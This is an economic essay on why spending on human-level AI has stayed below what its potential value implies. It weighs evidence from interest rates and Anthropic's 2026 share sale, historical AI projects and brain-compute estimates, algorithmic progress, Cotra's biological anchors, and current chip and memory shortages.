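Developers may expect to keep very little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that between 1948 and 2001, innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers. At that rate, a developer whose systems did 10% of the world's work would earn $110 billion a year instead of $500 billion.

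Investors' inability to keep most of the gains, called low appropriability, could explain much of what GATE doesn't. If the right amount of spending is proportional to the share of the value that investors keep, as it is in the formula with doublings, then GATE's optimum falls from $25 trillion to $550 billion, close to what the largest technology companies spend. The match is partly luck, because Nordhaus's figure is an average over very different innovations, GATE's optimum wouldn't scale so neatly, and much of the companies' spending has other purposes. Still, low appropriability is probably a bigger part of the answer than the test with spillovers suggests. It explains why firms don't spend $25 trillion, though not why they would ignore a prize of $110 billion a year.

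Innovators keep so little partly because rivals copy them. Suppose a task costs $50 in wages and a machine can do it for $1. A company with the only such machine could charge $40 and keep $39. Once a rival brings out an equally good one, the two will undercut each other until the price is not far above $1, and customers will get nearly all the benefit. A developer's profit therefore depends heavily on how long it stays ahead. If it expects rivals to catch up in six months, the eventual size of the market hardly matters to it.

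But rivalry also gives firms a reason to spend more. An extra billion dollars may decide which company builds human-level AI first, even if it barely changes the date. The winner then gains mostly at the loser's expense, and the two may pay for much of the same research twice. GATE doesn't capture the net effect of rivalry because it models a single planner who makes all the decisions. Competition could easily produce very high spending that does little to bring human-level AI closer.

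Uncertainty also matters because investors can often pay to learn more before they commit, which GATE doesn't capture well. For example, a $100 billion project with a 5% chance of earning $1 trillion loses $50 billion on average, so nobody should fund it. But if a $2 billion experiment could show whether the project would work, paying for the experiment and going ahead only if it succeeded would make an average profit of $43 billion. A sensible investor would therefore spend little until there was a good sign and then spend a great deal. On this view, low spending before the recent language models doesn't prove that investors overlooked the prize, though they may have missed some cheap experiments worth doing.

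Financing is a limit at GATE's scale, but less so for today's projects. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) notes that this beat the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June. Raising $25 trillion in one year would take about 300 sales of that size.

Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments with partners including Amazon and Google, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Its record share sale and a $26 billion private placement together raised about 12% of that. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or further share sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would like to use debt at some point and hopes for an investment-grade credit rating.

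Lenders are poorly suited to funding a gamble on AGI, though, because they earn only interest if it succeeds and may lose the loan if it fails. They mostly lend against income they can foresee, which favours products that customers want now over research that might pay off hugely or not at all.

Firms may also prefer narrow products because they are safer. An older online comment, *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, argues that most companies can use simple models, that a system for a few tasks is much easier to test than one for every task, and that work on AGI takes money away from tools that make human employees more productive. These are good reasons for an insurance company not to start an AGI project, but they do much less to explain why nobody has built AGI, since a few large developers would be enough, and those developers can already sell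 general models that are well below human level.

Demand for particular products can still influence what developers work on. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club* reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who use its models for computer coding. Such a company has a strong reason to make its next model better at coding, and a weaker reason to spend the same money on a missing ability that might take ten years to develop. How much this delays human-level AI depends on whether better coding helps with the rest of the problem. If coding agents speed up AI research, working on the profitable product may also be a fast way to reach human-level AI.

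### What interest rates imply

Financial markets can show whether investors expect explosive economic growth, because such growth would affect the price of almost everything. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the best indicator is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now. Many would rather borrow, as a medical student does. If everyone wants to borrow and few want to lend, interest rates must rise until enough people are willing to save. The standard formula is

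r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. ρ (rho) measures how strongly people prefer having things sooner, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly people value an extra dollar less as they get richer. If γ is 1, somebody who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and γ at 1. With these values, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30%, their threshold for transformative AI, gives 31%. Economists disagree about γ, but even at 0.5, the lowest value in the range Chow and colleagues cite, 30% growth would mean a rate of 16%. Expecting AI to kill everyone should also push rates up, because people would have less reason to save.

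The paper also checks whether growth and interest rates are related in this way in practice. It uses inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, to avoid guessing what inflation investors expected. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher long-term real rates tended to come before faster growth.

Real interest rates are far below 16%, let alone 31%. In the original online version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong. If the first is true, investment in AGI is low because investors don't expect it to work soon.

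But low rates are weaker evidence than they look, because the formula above assumes that people know what growth will be. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth will jump from 1% to 30% in ten years and stay there, and a 90% chance that nothing will change. A 30-year bond would lose nearly all its value if growth jumped and almost none otherwise, so its price should fall by about a tenth. Spread over 30 years, that drop raises the yearly interest rate from 2% to only 2.35%. Even a 50% chance of explosive growth would raise it only to about 4.3%. We can therefore infer from bond prices that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but it would be very hard to tell whether they give it a 10% chance. A 10% chance at a share of $50 trillion a year would still justify a lot of research.

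Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that "economic growth" is not one thing. The interest-rate argument needs an extra dollar to lose value as people get richer. That would happen if AI mostly gave us more of what we already have. But if AI produced a treatment for ageing that cost $200,000, people might want to save for it, and interest rates need not rise much. Chow and colleagues accept this exception. They also accept that if people care only about being richer than their neighbours, growth that lifts everyone equally would leave an extra dollar as valuable as before.

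Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people save more when they are afraid of ending up poor. A worker who thinks that AI will either make everybody rich or take her job may well save more, for example. The version of the formula that allows for this subtracts ½γ² times the variance of growth. If γ is 2 and growth has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, this lowers the interest rate by two percentage points.

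Fear for one's place in the future economy may also push interest rates up. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which people who are wealthy when transformative AI arrives control more of its labour. People therefore compete for wealth beforehand, which raises interest rates substantially in the model. This effect would make low rates stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon. But it requires investors to expect that wealth will buy a share of AI labour, which they may never have considered.

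The best recent evidence comes from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), which examines US government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Interest rates on long-term bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simple argument predicts that good news about growth would raise rates instead.

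Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad by checking whether the forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved earlier or later around each release. Interest rates fell mainly around the releases that moved the date earlier. They also tested whether falls of this size would often occur around randomly chosen dates, and they dropped up to three releases at a time to make sure that a few unusual ones weren't responsible. Thirty dates is a small sample, since wars, elections and central banks also move the market, but the pattern probably isn't just noise.

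Its meaning is much less clear. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, the average release lowered investors' expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd if better AI made investors expect less growth. Other economists have suggested that good news about AI shifts wealth to rich people, who save more of it, or improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

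In a separate study, Björkegren found that interest rates fell around the release of models whose developers kept the weights private, but rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One possible reason is that investors expect the gains from private models to go mainly to their owners, and the gains from open ones to spread through the economy. If so, bond prices reflect beliefs about who will benefit from AI as well as how powerful it will be, and we can't separate the two using a single interest rate.

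### What Anthropic's share price shows

The share price of a company trying to build AGI might seem a better guide than the price of a bond, which reflects expectations about the whole economy. Anthropic was the first leading model developer to go public. It priced its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day. The company was then worth about $1.75 trillion, including employees' stock options, according to Gulf News. Investors had valued it at $380 billion in February, according to Fortune's (2026) coverage of an earlier funding round, and at $965 billion in late May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

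Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their IPO price on a day when American share indexes fell to their lowest level in seven months (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors were clearly eager to own this company, so it is hard to argue that nobody will fund a developer that aims to build human-level AI.

A company's share price doesn't show whether its investors expect AGI. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year would pay $1.75 trillion for a company that made a profit of $175 billion a year indefinitely. That profit is about 0.35% of the world's labour bill, and a company might earn it from very good tools for programmers and office workers. The same investor would also pay $1.75 trillion for a company with a 35% chance of making the $500 billion a year in the earlier example and a 65% chance of making nothing.

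Explosive growth could lower the value of a company that would profit from it. If the real interest rate is 2%, a payment of $1 trillion in ten years is worth about $820 billion today. If growth drives the rate up to 31%, the same payment is worth about $67 billion. For this reason, Chow and colleagues prefer bonds to shares as evidence.

Some buyers also had motives other than confidence in Anthropic's future. Lukas Muehlbauer, an analyst at the research firm IPOX, told The Korea Times that some of the demand might come from investors afraid of missing out. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and several chipmakers bought the $26 billion of shares in the private placement. Google supplies computing to Anthropic, so some of its money may come back as sales. That can be a sensible investment, but it is weaker evidence of confidence than the same sum from a pension fund that sells nothing to Anthropic.

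The price also leaves out most of the harm AI might do. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) points out that even somebody who fears a catastrophe can sensibly buy the shares, because she makes money if the fears are wrong and her losses won't matter if they are right. Investors who reason like this will fund AI without accounting for the worst outcomes, which makes underinvestment less likely.

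### What the current spending is for

A large part of the $725 billion is for purposes other than AGI. Technology companies build data centres to rent out computing, store customers' files, rank search results and advertisements, and run the AI models that people already use. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and earns $3 billion a year, after running costs, for five years. It returns $15 billion, so even a company that thought AGI was impossible would want it.

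Anthropic's computing commitments are similar. The company can use the same chips to train a more capable model or to serve paying customers, and it can shift more of them to customers if research stalls. This flexibility makes the commitments less risky than they look, as long as demand holds up. It also means that nobody can tell from the total size of its contracts how strongly the company believes in AGI.

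Economists Wachter and Wachter, cited by Andrews and Farboodi, argue that such high spending on AI, together with industry forecasts, implies that companies expect fast economic growth, though with great uncertainty. That is reasonable, because at some level of spending existing customers can no longer pay for it all. But companies could expect AI to raise growth substantially without expecting it to do everyone's job.

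The purpose of the spending matters more for judging what investors believe than for how much progress it produces. A company that buys chips to serve customers can later use them to train a new model, and income from those customers can pay for research that no investor would have funded. The $725 billion is therefore more than investors are betting on human-level AI, but the boom may be doing more to bring it closer than that figure suggests.

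## Could more money have built human-level systems decades ago?

More money almost certainly could not have built human-level systems for most of the period before the recent spending boom, although researchers have wanted to build them since the 1950s and some of the ideas behind today's models date from the 1960s. In 1997, enough computing power to train GPT-4 within a year would have cost about as much as everything the world produced that year. By 2012 it would have cost a few billion dollars, but nobody yet knew how to train such a model.

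### Early forecasts and big projects

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected researchers to largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. They had some reason for optimism, since programs could already prove theorems in logic and solve school algebra problems.

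Many of these programs worked by searching through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows very fast with their length. With ten options at each step, there are 10 billion possible ten-step sequences and 100 billion eleven-step ones. Ten times the budget would let a program search just one step further. The mathematician James Lighthill emphasized this "combinatorial explosion" in a critical report for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. Government funding for AI then ended at most British universities, and American defence funding also fell in the mid-1970s. The cuts probably prevented some good research, but more money for search programs of this kind would have achieved very little.

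Governments spent much more in the 1980s. Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost roughly $400 million. Its planners wanted computers that could reason, translate and hold a conversation. Its engineers built fast machines for logical inference but found few uses for them, and cheap ordinary workstations soon matched their speed. The US Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Its managers promised a driverless military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles, along with general advances in machine intelligence. The vehicle could follow roads slowly, but the project came nowhere near a general intelligence.

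Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to give a computer common sense. His staff wrote down millions of facts and rules that everybody knows, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. He hoped Cyc would eventually have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. By common estimates, the project cost about $200 million and took about 2,000 person-years over four decades. It had some commercial uses, but people still had to supply most of its knowledge by hand.

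These three projects show that a direct, well-funded attempt could fail, but they are weak evidence about what an enormous budget would have done. Adjusted for inflation, together they cost about as much as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in two days of 2026.

### How much computing power a brain needs

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that slow computers were the main obstacle. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. He expected cheap machines to be powerful enough to match the brain in the 2020s.

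His estimate starts with the retina, as Moravec (1998) explains in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A computer-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so doing the retina's job takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If it does a similar amount of computation for its size, matching it would take 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

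Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing speed against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was about as fast as a general-purpose machine doing 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the check is weak, because a tenth or a thousandth might sound just as plausible.

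A more thorough estimate came from Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), he used four methods:

- He counted the brain's signals. If between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ electrical pulses reach synapses, the connections between neurons, each second, and imitating the effect of each pulse takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain needs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
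- He scaled up from parts of the brain whose work computers can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina.
- He used the physical minimum of energy for erasing a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests a ceiling of around 10²¹ FLOP per second.
- He considered how much information the brain can move from one place to another, though he found this harder to turn into a number.

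Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and, in the summary Open Philanthropy published, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough. This is about ten times Moravec's figure, although an instruction and a FLOP aren't quite the same. The range runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, a machine at the top of the range becomes affordable about 27 years after one at the bottom.

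Even Moravec's lower figure was too expensive for the early researchers. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that a computer doing a million instructions a second cost about a million dollars in the 1970s. Matching the brain would have taken 100 million of them, for $100 trillion. By the time he wrote *Rise of the Robots*, a $1,600 Apple laptop did more than 500 million instructions a second, so 200,000 laptops would have matched the brain's computing power for $320 million. A government could have afforded that, but no employer would pay $320 million to replace one clerk, because the economic incentive was to build a machine that could do a person's work for less than the person cost.

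Researchers could also have made more use of falling computer prices. According to Moravec, the computers used for AI and robotics stayed at about a million instructions a second until around 1990, because researchers spent less as prices fell instead of buying faster machines. By the mid-1980s, a computer of that speed cost tens of thousands of dollars. A laboratory that had kept spending a million dollars would have had perhaps 30 times as much computing power as other laboratories, which might have made many experiments possible. It would still have had less than a millionth of the computing power he estimated for a human brain.

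### Training GPT-4 on an old supercomputer

A computer as fast as a brain also needs something worth running, and with current methods, that means training a model. GPT-4's training took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 did about 10¹² operations a second, so it would have needed

2 × 10²⁵ / 10¹² = 2 × 10¹³ seconds

or about 630,000 years. The fastest machine in late 2012 did about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would have needed about 35 years.

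These comparisons are rough. The supercomputer speeds are for 64-bit arithmetic, while developers train most models with shorter, less precise numbers. The old machines could have run somewhat faster with shorter numbers, though they lacked the special circuits that modern chips use to process them so quickly. But the speeds also come from a benchmark that suits supercomputers. The old machines would probably have reached only part of those speeds when training a large network, because training constantly moves data between processors. The two errors partly cancel out, and even a machine ten times faster than the 1997 supercomputer would have needed 63,000 years.

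Buying more supercomputers would have shortened the time needed to train GPT-4. To finish in one year, a developer in 1997 would have needed 630,000 of them. At $50 million each, they would have cost about $32 trillion, roughly the world's output that year. In 2012, 35 machines at about $100 million each would have been enough. Several governments and companies could have afforded the $3.5 billion total. GPT-4 is well below human level, so a human-level system would probably have cost more.

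The $3.5 billion price also assumes that the buyer already knew the methods of 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023. If that applies to GPT-4, matching it with the methods of 2012 would have taken about 120,000 years on that year's fastest machine. So money could have bought the hardware by 2012, but the buyer would also have had to fund the development of many new methods.

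### Could better ideas have needed much less?

Voss and Jovanović (2023) argue in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* that the main problem has always been missing ideas. They say that very few of the world's tens of thousands of AI researchers have worked directly on AGI, and that no project has had both the right theory and enough money. In their view, academics need publications and companies need impressive demonstrations, so both try to beat existing benchmarks, on which an early general system would do badly. The paper also describes a "Narrow AI Trap", in which a programmer under pressure for results works out the solution herself and builds it into the program, so most of the intelligence is hers rather than the program's.

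Voss and Jovanović's account of the incentives is convincing, and it fits Goertzel's memory of being treated as a nutcase. It's much less clear that a better-funded search would have found the right theory. Lenat spent decades pursuing his theory, and so has Voss, whose company builds Aigo, a rival to language models. According to *Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023), Aigo's architecture has been used for both AGI research and commercial products for 20 years. Voss and Jovanović would reply that such projects had too little money, but they also suggest that hardware may not be a major bottleneck, citing ChatGPT's success. That is an odd example, because ChatGPT's developers needed hardware that nobody could have bought ten years earlier.

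The human brain is a better argument that human-level systems could have been built decades ago, since it is a general intelligence that doesn't need a data centre. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, a twentieth of what GPT-4's training took. So there may well be a way to learn that needs less compute and achieves much more. But a baby starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and a programmer would have to supply whatever evolution contributed.

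Recent progress also suggests that the first method to reach a given level of ability uses much more compute than necessary. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the models that reached each level with the least training compute. It finds that the compute needed to match an already achieved level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would fall by a factor of 256 to 3,600 in two years. Some of the saving may come from training small models on the output of large ones, which wouldn't have helped the first developer to reach a level.

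The table shows how long each calculation would take on one old supercomputer.

| | FLOP | Fastest machine of 1997 | Fastest machine of late 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's level with the methods of 2012 | 7 × 10²⁸ | 2 billion years | 120,000 years |
| GPT-4's actual training | 2 × 10²⁵ | 630,000 years | 35 years |
| A brain's first 32 years | 10²⁴ | 32,000 years | 21 months |
| GPT-4's level after two more years of progress | 6 × 10²¹ to 8 × 10²² | 180 to 2,500 years | 4 to 50 days |

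Better ideas could have made an enormous difference in 2012, but much less in 1997, when even the most optimistic compute estimate in the table amounted to a year on 180 of the world's fastest computers. In the 1970s, better ideas would have been almost useless. Nobody has given a good reason to expect a method that needs a million times less compute than a brain, though one may exist.

### Finding the ideas also took computers

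If compute was cheap enough by 2012, a generous funder might have been able to get the methods of 2023 early by paying clever people to look for them. This would have been hard if the methods' advantages only appear in large experiments.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They removed modern improvements and measured how much extra compute a model needed to reach the same score. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The big exception was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It lets a model compare every word in a passage with the others directly, whereas the older LSTM design reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary.

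The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the experiment. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy target score and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to a factor of 77 at the training budgets of 2017 and 352 at those of 2023. They attribute 88% of the total improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Their extrapolation goes far beyond their experiments and depends heavily on how well they trained the LSTMs, so the exact numbers could easily be wrong. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), credited the Transformer with only about a fifth of the gains over nine years, but acknowledged that the Transformer's measured importance may depend on the evaluation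 method.

If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, a researcher with a small computer could have invented the Transformer and discarded it because its advantages would not have shown at that scale. One of their smaller experiments, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, would have taken more than 300 years on a typical AI researcher's machine in the 1980s, which ran a million operations a second. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson and colleagues, 2025) reviews individual methods and also concludes that the most important advances tend to depend on compute. A co-author of that paper adds in an article for Epoch AI that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

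But what was a lot of compute for a 1980s laboratory isn't much for a supercomputer. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in pre-training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the inventors of each used in their published experiments. About half needed no more than it took to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. All the experiments in the Transformer paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the fastest supercomputer of 2012 could have done in 37 minutes and the fastest of 1997 in about 15 months.

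Barnett acknowledges that he leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. If finding the design took a hundred times the compute reported in the paper, the 2012 machine would still have finished in under three days, but the 1997 machine would have needed more than a century.

A well-funded programme in about 2010 could plausibly have discovered the Transformer several years early, and its experiments would have been large enough to show that it was better than existing designs. Even a well-funded programme couldn't have done this in 1985. The researchers in 2010 would still have had to think of the design, though, and nobody knows how many more researchers that would have taken.

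### The hardware lottery

Hardware also influences which ideas researchers take seriously. Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Her main example in *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is the neural network, the kind of program behind all large language models. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to adjust a network's parameters, in 1963, and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with a design for recognising images that is still in use. But most of the field didn't accept deep neural networks as promising until decades later.

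Ordinary processors were bad at training neural networks. Training takes huge numbers of simple multiplications that can run in parallel, but these processors did them largely one after another and spent much of their time waiting for data from memory. Some engineers built parallel computers in the 1980s, but Hooker notes that most of these, including the Fifth Generation machines, favoured programs that reason with logical rules and suited neural networks poorly. LISP and Prolog, the most popular programming languages in AI at the time, were also better suited to logical rules than to neural networks.

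Chip companies developed graphics processors, or GPUs, for video games. GPUs do many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to use them for neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

This is the best argument that earlier money was spent on the wrong things. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million, so the Fifth Generation budget could have paid for at least five attempts at a good chip for neural networks. Better chips might have led to useful speech and image recognition many years sooner, but they wouldn't have produced a human-level system. Even if they had made the fastest machine of 1997 a hundred times faster, training GPT-4 on it would have taken 6,300 years.

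The hardware lottery could also be causing researchers to overlook better ideas today. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to fix weaknesses of the usual one. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. If a much cheaper route to human-level AI also runs badly on GPUs, researchers may have already tried it and given up too soon. But most slow methods are slow because they are bad, so this is only a reason to test more of them properly.

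### Cotra's forecast from biology

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used estimates of the brain's computing power to estimate how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" system and forecast when somebody could afford it. A transformative system is roughly one that could do most of the work of human scientists.

Since nobody knows the first number, Cotra used six comparisons with biology, called anchors. Epoch AI describes one as all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved, and another as the computation one brain does up to the age of 32. Three more assume a model about as powerful as the brain and use the known relation between a model's size and the data it needs. They differ in how long the model must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. If it takes a second, the model can learn from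 billions of attempts with fairly little compute, but if it takes a month, each attempt requires far more. The last anchor bases the model's size on the amount of information in the human genome.

Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into a range of estimates for the computation required. She then projected how much developers would spend, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how quickly better methods would reduce the requirement. Her median forecast was around 2050.

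Cotra's first two trends have held up well. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), a blogger's retrospective, credits her with more or less predicting the rush to build data centres. It relies on a comparison by John Crox, who found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 3.6-fold a year and the efficiency of training methods about 3-fold. Cotra had expected methods to improve by only about 30% a year. Over five years, a 30% annual improvement makes training 3.7 times as efficient, while a threefold annual improvement makes it 243 times as efficient.

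Cotra's main source on how fast methods improve was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She expected slower progress on a transformative system than on a narrow task with a clear score, so she assumed a lower rate. Alexander points out that AlexNet's level had become easy to reach, and that methods improve faster on harder tasks. Cotra had also warned that she had spent less time on this trend than on any other part of the model.

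If Gundlach and colleagues are right, though, much of the threefold rate comes from the Transformer's advantage growing as developers use more compute. Someone who had kept training small models would have seen far less progress, perhaps not much more than Cotra expected.

Cotra also estimated how much less efficient her hypothetical model would be than the brain. She compared technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and settled on a factor of about 300. David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in *Open Thread 422* (Alexander, 2026), objects that most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. That's a serious flaw, because a forecaster using them in 2000 would have concluded that AI methods were already about as good as they were in 2020.

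Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, doubted that extra compute could replace missing ideas in the way Cotra's model assumed. *Bio Anchors*, an online collection about the debate, records his challenge to play Go at a professional level using 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players, but only methods from 2006. Very few people would bet on that working. With old enough methods, the task may require more compute than any realistic budget could buy.

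Alexander considers Cotra's headline date about twenty years too late. He judges it mainly against newer forecasts, including Crox's recalculation of a later version of the model, which gives 2030. Nobody has built such a system yet, so her date could still prove more accurate than the newer forecasts.

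## Do chips, power and construction limit progress now?

Developers can now raise tens of billions of dollars, but they have to turn the money into chips, buildings and electricity before they can train a model. In 2026 some of their most important suppliers had almost nothing left to sell. These shortages slow AI progress, but it is unclear whether they also explain why nobody has built a human-level system, because nobody knows how much more compute such a system would take.

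### The growth of training compute and its cost

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates from November 2026. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times the estimate for GPT-4. Larger runs may well exist, because most leading developers no longer publish enough information for others to estimate their compute.

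At fivefold growth, the time it takes to multiply training compute by 100 is

ln 100 / ln 5 ≈ 2.9 years

The cost of a training run grows more slowly than its compute, because the performance a dollar buys in AI chips rises about 1.49 times a year. That is a factor of 3.1 over 2.9 years, so a run with 100 times the compute would then cost about 32 times as much. If a run costs $500 million today, one a hundred times larger would cost about $16 billion, and another hundredfold increase would raise the cost to about $500 billion, less than six years from now. If shortages stopped compute from getting cheaper, the first hundredfold increase would instead raise the cost to $50 billion. That is plausible, because renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, costs more now than it did several years ago.

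Part of the growth in training compute comes from longer runs, which can't continue for much longer. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year and will reach nine months around 2027. Beyond that, a developer would probably do better to wait and start a shorter run with better chips and methods. Chip supply is also growing too slowly to keep training compute growing at its current rate. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The table shows how much difference these limits would make if performance per dollar kept improving at its present rate.

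| Yearly growth in training compute | Time to multiply it by 100 | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (the trend since 2020) | 2.9 years | 32-fold |
| 3.6-fold (the trend without longer runs) | 3.6 years | 24-fold |
| 2.5-fold (the growth in chip sales) | 5.0 years | 13-fold |

### From a dollar to a trained model

An AI chip contains logic dies, which do the calculations, and stacks of fast memory beside them. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, 63% of spending on AI chip components went to memory, 15% to the packaging that joins the parts, 13% or 14% to logic dies, and the rest to other parts.

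Manufacturing delays new chips more than design does. Designing a chip usually takes years, but Nvidia and its rivals always have designs ready. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips. TSMC takes two to four years to build a new factory, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Customers have booked TSMC's newest production lines through 2028, along with all the capacity of a planned Arizona factory where construction hasn't started. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

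More money can still get an AI developer more logic chips by diverting factory capacity from other products. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, while most of the rest went into phones, computers and other equipment. AI companies could in theory outbid those buyers and get eight times as many chips from the same factories, but TSMC reserves capacity for reliable customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, because it worries that demand for AI may collapse.

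That worry also explains why chipmakers haven't already built the factories. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although ChatGPT had already set off the boom. TSMC's chief executive has said of AI demand, "I'm also very nervous about it." If somebody builds AGI, most of the profit will go to the developer and its customers, but if the boom ends, TSMC will be left with an empty factory. The potential profit from AGI therefore gives chipmakers a much weaker incentive to invest than it gives OpenAI or Anthropic.

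The worst current shortage is of memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies and uses three to four times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Samsung has already allocated all the HBM4, the current generation, that it will make in 2027, and expects the shortage to worsen that year and last into 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). SK Hynix, another of the three big producers, expects it to last until 2030, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports that one of SK Hynix's new plants will cost $13 billion and will not start production until 2030.

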